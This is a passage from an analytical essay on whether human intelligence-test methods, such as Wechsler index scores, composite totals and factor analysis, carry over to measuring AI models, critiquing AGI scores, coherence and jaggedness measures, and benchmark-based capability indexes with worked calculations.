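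According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without drawing on research into human intelligence tests. But since 2024, several groups have borrowed from that research, some using the tests themselves and others the theory behind them.

### Wechsler subtests for language models

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues gave ten language models subtests from the WAIS-IV. They turned the items into written prompts and added the picture tasks for the six models that could process images. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers against the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

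The researchers could not calculate an FSIQ, because it requires processing speed and they saw no way to give those subtests to a model and still compare it fairly with people. The other three indexes were extremely uneven:

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 92 |
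| Gemini Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 89 |
| Gemini Goldfish | 141 | 145 | 52 | 93 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 64 |

The researchers give the same base rate, 0.2 percent, for all six models' gaps between verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning, although the gaps range from 64 to 89 points. That is probably the lowest rate in the norm tables. If the two indexes correlate at 0.5, about one person in 100,000 would have a verbal score at least 64 points above the perceptual one, and fewer than one in 500 million would have a gap of at least 89 points.

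A clinician who followed the 2004 decision sequence would reject both the FSIQ and the GAI for every one of these models. GPT-4o's scores show why a clinician might want to. It scored 15, 16 and 19 on the verbal subtests and 1, 2 and 6 on the perceptual ones, with Figure Weights replacing Block Design, which requires hands. The six scores sum to 59, one less than the average of 60, so its GAI would be about 99. Anyone who saw only that number would think GPT-4o performed like an average adult, but it outscored 99.7 percent of people on the verbal index and only 0.3 percent on the perceptual one.

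The index scores can mislead in the same way. Gemini Nano, a small model, scored 19 on Information (general knowledge), 4 on Vocabulary and 1 on Similarities, which gave it an unremarkable verbal comprehension index of 89.

What each score measures matters more than the gaps. On Digit Span, a person hears the digits once and must remember them. The models still had the digits in the prompt while they answered, so a score of 19 mostly shows that they could copy text accurately. The researchers acknowledge that the written format sometimes gave the models this kind of advantage. It could also work against them, since some models, when told to listen, replied that they could not hear.

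The published standard errors do not apply to language models either. Klein and Kovacs (2024) gave two chatbots the same vocabulary test three times in *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*. Both did better than about 95 percent of people, but the answer changed between sessions on 42 percent of the items that came up more than once.

The 2024 scores describe models that newer ones have long since overtaken. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, built nine harder subtests, because the models had hit the ceiling of the human test on some tasks and the floor on others. The longest digit strings on the Wechsler test have nine digits, while the new strings have up to 1,600. The researchers call the set the AIQ Benchmark, for "artificial intelligence quotient", but they report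 percentages of correct answers rather than an IQ:

| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Working memory (average of four subtests) | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| Algebra problems in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| The same kind of problem in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing visual patterns | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

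The researchers conclude that the models reason much better in words than in pictures and that their grasp of visual scenes remained "largely stagnant". This conclusion fits Gemini 2.5 Pro better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 38 of the 39 algebra problems right in both forms. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding missing parts rose by 27 percentage points over the period, though it was still one of the model's two lowest scores.

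Without a human norm group, a gap between two of these percentages may only mean that one subtest was harder. An overall percentage also depends on the weights. Gemini 1.5 Flash gets 66 percent if every item counts equally, but 52 percent if every subtest does. The first figure is higher because vocabulary, its best subtest, supplies 184 of the 428 items. As with people, the choice of weights hardly matters when the profile is flat, and both methods give 95 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

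### An AGI score built on the theory

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They decide which abilities to test using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is also the theory behind the Wechsler indexes. Kevin McGrew, a co-author, has published a version of the theory with 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the AGI score leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and forms ten domains from the rest.

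Each domain is worth 10 percent, and a system that can do every task scores 100 percent, which counts as AGI:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
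| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Within a domain, the points go to narrower abilities. In long-term memory storage, a system can earn 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist and 3 for remembering exactly. In one example, a user asks for a summary of the ending of a novel draft discussed the day before. Neither model earned any points in this domain. The definition describes the tasks without fixing a set of questions, and anyone can judge by hand whether a system can do them, so two graders may reach somewhat different totals.

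The total for GPT-5 was 58 percent in an earlier version of the work. Both figures are now out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the score still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published that November, still relied on the 2025 results. Other single scores cover newer models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150.0, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 and Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, scores 162.5. Although these figures look like IQs, their scale is not based on a human norm group.

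In the AGI score, as in the FSIQ, high scores in some areas can offset low scores in others. But the AGI score is the average of its ten domain scores, so unlike the FSIQ, it can never be higher or lower than all of its parts.

That average depends on choices that the theory does not settle. The choices listed in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) include the weights, the adaptation of human tests to machines and the rule for combining domains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half of its total score to a sensory and motor domain. A system with top marks for every kind of reasoning and no ability to sense or move would get 0.5 out of 1 on that score, while the AGI score would not count movement.

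The total score also depends on how the abilities are grouped. McGrew's list of 16 has a single ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which the AGI score divides into two domains. If they were one domain, GPT-5 would get 2 points out of 10 for it, and its total over nine domains would be 61 percent instead of 57.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they warn that the total "could be misleading". Their example is a system that scores 90 percent overall and zero on memory storage. Because the ten domains count equally, that system would have to score perfectly on the other nine, yet it would be useless for some work because it would forget what it learned each day. They recommend reporting the profile along with the total, which is also best practice for a child with uneven scores.

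They also describe how developers work around weaknesses. A model with no lasting memory can seem to have it if its developer puts weeks of notes into every prompt. The score then depends on what the tester counts as part of the system. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, according to AGI Society. It scored 99.9 percent when the software around it preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

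### A total that penalises imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for an ability that is missing altogether. The proposed replacement uses generalized means:

generalized mean = (average of the domain scores, each raised to the power p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more the weakest scores count. For a system that scores 90 on one domain and 10 on another, the three means are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati calculates the mean for values of p from −1 to 1 and takes the average of the results:

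| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's score drops from 58 to 24 under the stricter measure. Fourati justifies this measure partly with human psychometrics, arguing that a person's overall score reflects "consistent adequacy" across the main abilities and that extreme imbalance is associated with impairment rather than high general intelligence.

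The first claim is wrong because the FSIQ is a sum, and nobody deducts points for an uneven profile. The gifted child with a verbal score of 150 and a processing speed of 66 still had an FSIQ of 117. The evidence on scatter doesn't justify deducting points either, since on average the FSIQ predicts school achievement about equally well for people with and without ordinary gaps.

The second claim is partly right, because one severe weakness can disable someone, but psychologists treat that as separate from the person's general intelligence. The closest human parallel to GPT-5's zero is Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953. He needed care for the rest of his life, yet after the operation his IQ was 112 on a Wechsler test, which did not require him to remember anything overnight.

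Fourati also cites the positive manifold and the finding that weak working memory or slow processing can limit reasoning. The positive manifold lets a sum of scores estimate *g*, but it does not mean that a low score cancels a high one. If weak memory does limit someone's reasoning, their reasoning score is already lower as a result, so a penalty for imbalance would count the same weakness twice.

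Generalized means do not work properly even on human scores, because the IQ scale has no true zero and the size of the penalty therefore depends on which scale the psychologist uses. A child with index scores of 140, 125, 110, 95 and 80 has an average of 110 and a harmonic mean of about 106. On the subtest scale, the same results are 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6. Their harmonic mean is 10.3, which corresponds to an index score of about 102.

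The AGI score does have a zero, but there the trouble is that a single zero dominates the result. Harmonic and geometric means break down when a score is exactly zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth. With the same domain scores, GPT-5's result would change as follows:

| Change to GPT-5's scores | Ordinary average | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 24 |
| Memory storage rises from 0 to 1 percent | 58 | 36 |
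| Memory storage rises from 0 to 30 percent | 61 | 55 |
| Storage and retrieval count as one domain | 62 | 55 |

Fourati uses the rise to 30 percent as an example and regards the large gain as a merit of the measure, because it rewards progress on the worst bottleneck. But in the last row, redrawing the boundary between two kinds of memory more than doubles GPT-5's result, although the model has made no progress. This makes the measure much more fragile than the average it is meant to improve on.

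Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test, where two versions of the model got about 18 and 10 percent. GPT-4's score of 7 is also close to the 6 percent it got on another hard test. This is weak evidence, because a model's percentage depends on how hard the test's makers chose to make the test. An easier test would have matched the ordinary average instead. A better check would be whether the measure predicts how well a range of systems do at real work.

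There is also an engineering argument, independent of psychometrics, that the weakest ability limits the result when a job requires every ability at once. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point by comparing a mind to an engine with defective parts. It is a good reason to worry about a system that has to manage a project for months, but it may hardly matter if a system that translates letters can't remember yesterday's.

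### Measuring jaggedness separately

Another option is to leave the total alone and report the unevenness as a second number. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model jagged if its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern. They propose a jaggedness index with two steps:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation, limited to the range −3 to 3

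jaggedness index = standard deviation of the model's z-scores

The limit keeps one very high superhuman score from outweighing the rest. An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people at everything, so the index doesn't measure how capable the model is.

Morris and colleagues illustrate it with two tasks. One is the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and the other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the calculation goes as follows:

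1. It solved 13.20 of the AIME problems on average. The human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99.
2. It solved 41 percent of the visual puzzles. The human average is 64.2 percent and the standard deviation 22.8, so its z-score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02.
3. The mean of the two is 0.49, and each lies 1.50 away from it. The jaggedness index is therefore 1.50.

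With only two tasks, the index is always half the gap between them. Multiplying the gap by 15 puts it on the IQ scale:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Mean | Jaggedness index | Gap on the IQ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 | 45 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 | 27 points |

Both models fail the 23-point rule. If the two tests correlated at 0.5 in people, the average person would have an index of 0.4. Fewer than 1 in 300 people would have a gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but about 1 in 14 would have one as large as Gemini 3 Pro's. By this measure, clinicians would quite often see people as uneven as the newer model.

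That comparison is shaky because the two human groups differ so much. The AIME takers were strong mathematics students, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the baseline for the puzzles is a general one. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. Their indexes would then be about 2.0 and 1.3, and their gaps about 60 and 38 points. A Wechsler profile avoids this problem because the same norm group takes every subtest.

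The tests also have ceilings. A model with perfect results on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, so it would still look somewhat jagged even though it could not improve on either test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already near the top in mathematics, where its successor could gain at most 0.51. It had much more room to improve on the puzzles, so the index was likely to fall whatever the developers did. The two tasks can support no more than an illustration of the method, which is how Morris and colleagues present them.

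The index is more informative when it is calculated from more scores, all normed on the same group. GPT-4o's three Wechsler index scores from 2024 give a value of 2.7, close to 2.8, the maximum possible with three scores. The boy in Pearson's sample report, with his 29-point gap, gets 0.68 from five index scores, and a typical person would get about 0.6.

Like a total measure of scatter in a child, though, the index does not show which abilities are high and which are low. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that excels at coding or science but has little common sense could cause accidents, while a jagged model might also be easier to control because it would need people to fill its gaps. Of two models with the same index, one could be prone to accidents and the other easier to control, so Morris and colleagues recommend publishing the profile as well.

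### Profiles with no total

Google DeepMind, where Morris works, has also published a framework without an overall score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. They draw on psychology and neuroscience in general rather than on one theory of test scores.

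A tester would give the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, the tester would combine the results into one score and work out what share of the sample the system outperforms. The framework has no formula for combining the ten faculty scores into one. The published profiles are of hypothetical systems because good tests of several faculties do not exist yet.

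It does, however, have rules for reading a profile, and under them a high score on one faculty can't make up for a low score on another. A system below the human median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". One above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at everything.

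These standards are also stricter than they sound. If the ten faculties correlate at 0.5 in people, only one adult in 11 would be above the median on all of them, and about one in 100,000 would be at the 99th percentile on all of them. Ten adults in 11 would therefore have significant cognitive weaknesses by the standard meant for machines. That standard may be sensible for a system that millions of people will use for different things, but a system that fails it may be no more uneven than a normal person.

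Burnell and colleagues also measure speed separately because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking, whereas the AGI score counts it as one of its ten parts. They would test the whole system with its built-in tools and give the human sample the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a search tool as a way of hiding a poor memory, so a model that relies on one could be marked down for memory under their scheme but not under Burnell and colleagues'.

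The OECD also publishes ratings without a total. Its AI Capability Indicators, introduced in 2025, rate AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, vision and the handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, the highest of which represents full human ability. The ratings describe the best that any AI can do on each scale, so a robot may set the level on one and a chatbot on another. An average of the nine would therefore not be the score of any existing system.

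Claims about a single model can involve the same confusion. In the same month that NVIDIA's head declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model had found the proof, and that Astra formalised and checked it.

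## Whether the case for a single score carries over to AI

The FSIQ stays useful for people with uneven scores because several conditions hold. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, and the subtests measure much the same thing in everyone who takes them. Each person belongs to the population that supplied the norms, and the total predicts things outside the test. If these conditions don't hold for an AI system, its total score may not mean much.

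### Whether models that are good at one thing are good at others

Researchers who treat each AI model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a subtest usually find a positive manifold. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed 12 tests taken by 591 models. A general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance. Its omega-hierarchical, the share of the total score's variance that comes from the general factor, was 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the overall score on the WISC-V. One factor alone did not fit the data well, so Ilić and Gignac added a weaker second factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

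Other early studies found more than one dimension. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) divided performance into comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but it covered only 29 models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) applied principal component analysis to 77 models from 21 families. The first component, which is the weighted total of scores that captures the most variance, was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. Smaller components reflected reasoning and programming.

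More recent work again finds one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 19 of the models had scores on all five main benchmarks.

The share of variance that a first component explains depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. For k tests with an average correlation of r, it is roughly:

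share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Five tests that correlate at 0.5, as in the simple model of the Wechsler indexes, give a share of 60 percent. Converting the AI results back into average correlations makes them easier to compare:

| Data | Models | Tests | Variance explained | Average correlation implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 0.66 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | 0.75 |
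| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Krakauer, with release date removed | 19 | 5 | 77% | 0.71 |
| People, in the simple model | – | 5 | 60% | 0.50 |

The first two rows come from factor analyses, in which the share is itself close to the average correlation.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower share, about half, from a larger and more varied set of benchmarks. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds and 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind. By any of these figures, abilities correlate across models about as strongly as they do across people, or more strongly.

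### What the common factor may consist of

Across children aged 6 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Publishers of intelligence tests remove this effect by comparing each child with others of the same age. AI researchers often pool models released years apart, and Epoch AI warns that this inflates the correlations between scores on different tasks, because such models differ on almost any task.

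In Krakauer's data, release date explained from 47 percent of the variance in scores (on school arithmetic problems) to 72 percent (on hard science questions). Date alone would therefore make scores on those two benchmarks correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, even if they were uncorrelated among models released on the same day. Removing a straight-line trend over time from every benchmark lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 percent, so date accounts for some of the common factor but far from all of it.

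Model size probably accounts for more. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that in the 29-model study the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values). Developers release large and small models at the same time, so adjusting for release date does not remove the effect of size. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which may make them good and bad at the same things.

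The factor may still be real, since a larger model may be better at nearly everything. But a buyer usually chooses between models of similar size and date, and correlations that come mainly from differences in size and date are a poor guide to whether the model that does best on one benchmark will do best on another.

The number of models also exaggerates the evidence. Many entries on public leaderboards are variants of the same few models, which different teams have trained a little further. If the 591 models came from 30 families of about 20, and variants within a family correlated at 0.9, they would carry roughly as much information as 33 unrelated models:

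effective number = number of models / (1 + (family size − 1) × correlation within families)

The 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.66 runs from about 0.61 to 0.70 with 591 independent models, and from about 0.41 to 0.82 with 33. The norm group for a children's test can also include siblings, but test publishers do not recruit 20 children from each family.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers invest in each because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

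A second, smaller component in Epoch AI's data offers some evidence for the contingent world. Models at one end were good at working through tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern at once as that of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known priorities.

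Psychologists have a similar dispute about *g*, but they can use the FSIQ without settling it because the correlations among human abilities are quite stable. If the correlations among AI abilities depend on what developers choose to train, they could change whenever developers change their plans. A mathematics score from a model trained only for mathematics, for example, would be almost no help in predicting the model's other abilities.

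Krakauer argues that the common factor has already weakened. It explained 92 percent of the variance in the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 percent among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to labs specialising.

The evidence for that is thin. The fall means that the average correlation dropped from 0.89 to 0.72, and with seven models in each group, sampling error could easily produce a drop of that size between any two benchmarks. A narrower range of ability would also lower the correlation, as it does when a sample of children is restricted to FSIQs of 80 to 120. If general ability varied a little over half as widely among the later models as among the earlier ones, the correlation would fall to 0.72 with no extra specialisation. Ceilings could narrow the range in this way, since strong models all score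 near the top of an easy benchmark.

Krakauer also removes the first component and finds that the remaining correlations are mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the average would be about −1/4 whether or not such trade-offs exist. When five tests contribute about equally to the first component, each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero, so a model that is above average on one test must be below average on others. It is more informative that the two hardest benchmarks, in mathematics and science, remain positively correlated after this step.

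### Whether the tests measure the same thing in models and people

Even a strong common factor among models need not be the *g* that psychologists estimate in people. To compare the two populations on one scale, a test needs measurement invariance. A simplified equation for each question or subtest is:

score = starting level + loading × ability + error

*Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to develop tests specifically for AI, explains how to check this. A researcher gives the same items to a sample of people and a sample of models, estimates the equation separately for each group, and tests whether the values differ. Both the loadings and the starting levels must match before a model's level can be compared with a person's.

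Such a study would need many models that are not closely related, and these are hard to find. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as the same conditions. A person doing mental arithmetic is not allowed to write anything down, but that rule has no obvious equivalent for a language model.

Most attempts have concerned personality and attitudes. *Position* uses a personality test as an example of invariance failing, and *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had already warned that a questionnaire's validity may not transfer from people to models. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people. The scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it. Tests of ability may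 do better, because a right answer to a mathematics problem is harder to fake than a tolerant answer to a questionnaire.

The clearest evidence against matching starting levels for abilities is that people and models find different questions hard. Skilled people who had, or were working towards, doctorates in other fields scored 22 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, which is below the score expected from guessing. Ordinary online workers solved 77 percent of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41 percent. Yet the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which collected these human results, places that model level with experts on technical and scientific benchmarks. No single ability level on a human scale would produce this combination.

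The same score can also mean different things if some systems have memorised answers. Publishers keep the Wechsler items confidential, but many benchmark questions are on the internet, where developers collect training text. If a system had memorised one benchmark, that score would stand out from the others. Memorising many would raise all of those scores and strengthen the common factor, so even a flat profile would not rule out memorisation.

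*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) rated each question for how unusual it was, how long it would take a person and how hard it was to guess. These three ratings alone predicted much of the models' success and failure. This suggests that benchmark scores partly reflect the questions' origin and format. It doesn't prove memorisation, because unusual and long questions also tend to demand more ability.

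Ceilings also limit the comparison. Krakauer considers a benchmark nearly useless for telling models apart once the best ones score above 90 percent, and developers keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones. IQ subtests have ceilings too, but few children reach them, and the same test can stay in use for a decade.

### Which population the score refers to

An FSIQ of 100 means average for people of the same age, and the correlations that justify the total come from those same people. GPT-4o is outside that population, and its Wechsler index scores from 2024 were 141 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 58 for perceptual reasoning. In the simple model with correlations of 0.5, this profile has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 46, and one person in 8.5 billion would be at least that far from the average. The normal distribution is unreliable so far out, but the conclusion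 that such a profile is extremely rare in people hardly depends on the exact figure.

For a child with a rare profile, a clinician has to weigh the chance that the model of human abilities still fits. For GPT-4o there is nothing to weigh, because nobody drew it from the human population. We can see what goes wrong by using the human correlations anyway:

1. The three indexes are 2.73 and 3.33 standard deviations above the human mean and 2.80 below it, which sums to 3.27.
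2. With three equally loaded indexes, the best estimate of *g* is 0.354 times that sum, or 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. On the IQ scale that is 117.
3. The prediction for an untested broad ability is 0.707 × 1.16, or 0.82 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 112.

A person with those scores should therefore be somewhat above average at, for example, remembering new information from one day to the next. But GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released before and after GPT-4o, both got zero for long-term memory storage in the AGI score.

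Ranking models against each other avoids much of this difficulty. Of the six models in that 2024 study, Gemini Flash came last or joint last on all three indexes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on two. Nearly any sensible total would put Sonnet above Flash. But whether Sonnet scored above or below the average person depends on the index.

The six models were uneven in similar ways, with strong verbal scores and weak perceptual ones. The shared part of this unevenness cancels when we compare the models, and it doesn't affect correlations across models, which depend only on how the models differ from one another. Models can therefore have a stronger positive manifold than people and still have profiles that almost no person has.

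The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into the problem when it added people to a scale built for models. The Epoch index's method rates a benchmark as difficult if models do badly on it. The lab entered groups of people as if they were models, using published human results, which it had for fewer than half of the scale's 38 benchmarks. The average human scored above both skilled generalists and experts in a field. Most of the average human's results came from common-sense tests, which people find easy but models had found hard, so the method gave the average human a high score.

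Missing data contributed to this strange ranking, since each group had results on only a few benchmarks. When the lab filled some gaps with estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, who still seemed to score too high. For its main analysis it dropped the eight benchmarks on which human and AI difficulty disagreed most:

| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
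| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

This order makes sense, but the lab got it by leaving out the tasks that make comparison with people difficult. The result supports the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro matched experts on a set of technical tests, but not that it is human-level in general. The lab warns that the scores do not mean a model can replace experts at work.

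A tester who compares a model with people has to choose which people. Morris and colleagues think average adults are an easier baseline to obtain, but that experts may be more useful for skills that affect safety or the economy. A model that writes code better than 99 percent of adults may pose no threat to a well-defended network, because most adults cannot write code at all.

Even a norm group of models would soon be out of date, because the leading AI models change every few months. The range of human ability changes slowly, so a publisher can keep its norms for years. Zhou and colleagues argue that factor analyses of AI depend too much on which models are in the sample. They point out that two early studies, only months apart, disagreed about the number of factors.

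### Whether the total predicts performance on new tasks

The strongest evidence for the FSIQ is that it predicts school achievement, and AI composites have some similar evidence. According to a summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch index, a model's combined capability score predicted the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time, better than the typical single benchmark did. The typical benchmark explained 62 percent of the variance. A fairly strong relationship was to be expected, because capability scores and task lengths both rise as models get newer and larger.

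Zhou and colleagues set a harder test, which is to predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. They took 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and had GPT-4o rate each one on 18 scales of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, from 0 to 5 or more. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. They then tested 15 models and worked out each one's ability on every scale:

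1. For a given scale, keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher.
2. Plot the model's success rate against the level of demand.
3. Fit a curve, and take the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had a measured ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It answered 62 percent of the questions correctly. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower that rate to below 40 percent but leave the ability at 4.3. Measuring these abilities also doesn't require a norm group, because each depends only on the model's own answers.

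The researchers trained a separate program for each model to make predictions from the 18 demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared these programs with two others that worked from the text of the question. One used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the other was a small language model with extra training for the task.

The score for each method is how often it gives a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect predictions 1. The averages give more weight to the stronger models:

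| Information used | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, length and difficulty of guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Question text, by word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | Much lower |
| Question text, by a trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | Much lower |
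| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The demand ratings did about as well as the trained language model on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. They also gave more accurate probabilities.

The last row is weaker evidence against a single score than it looks. Average accuracy gives every question the same chance of success, so it cannot score above 0.5 on this measure. Clinicians cannot use an FSIQ to predict which spelling words a child will get wrong either. A fairer comparison would use a predictor that combines the model's total score with a rating of each question's overall difficulty. If 18 separate abilities predicted much better than that, it would show that the profile is useful. The comparisons in the table mostly show the value of knowing what a question demands.

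The ability profiles do show differences that a total can hide. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, answered 68 percent of the questions correctly, and a DeepSeek model with 14 billion answered 70 percent. Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while models trained to reason at length did better on logic and mathematics. Going by that pattern, the Llama model would be the better choice for history questions and the DeepSeek model for algebra problems.

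In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether strengths make up for weaknesses. They turned the gap between each ability and the matching demand into a chance of success, then combined the chances with a generalised mean, the formula Fourati uses to penalise imbalance. An ordinary average, which allows full compensation, scored 0.741. A mean with a power of 0.25, which gives low values somewhat more weight, scored 0.757, and the stricter geometric mean scored 0.738. A mild penalty for weak abilities therefore improved predictions slightly, but the stricter penalty did not. This result concerns the demands of a single question, where lacking one ability can easily lead to failure, and it does not support lowering a model's overall score as sharply as Fourati does.

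None of this settles whether a total predicts less well for jagged models. A test like the school studies would predict a model's performance on new tasks from its total, its jaggedness and the interaction between the two. The school studies needed hundreds of children to detect even a large effect, and perhaps only a few dozen model families count as independent cases. In Zhou and colleagues' data, moving to new benchmarks hurt predictions most for the reasoning models. But those predictions came from ratings of the questions rather than from a total, and the researchers attributed much of the loss to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the training data.

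### Tracking progress and judging risk

Those who favour a single capability score mostly want to measure progress over time. Models reach the ceiling of an individual benchmark within a few years, so no one benchmark can be used to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index links 41 benchmarks through the models they have in common, so the scale outlasts any one test. Epoch AI found that the best scores on the index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. According to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic has its own version with about 300 models.

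The reason the abilities rise together matters little for this purpose. If developers are funding each improvement separately, the index still tracks their combined progress, though a forecast based on it assumes that they will keep funding those improvements.

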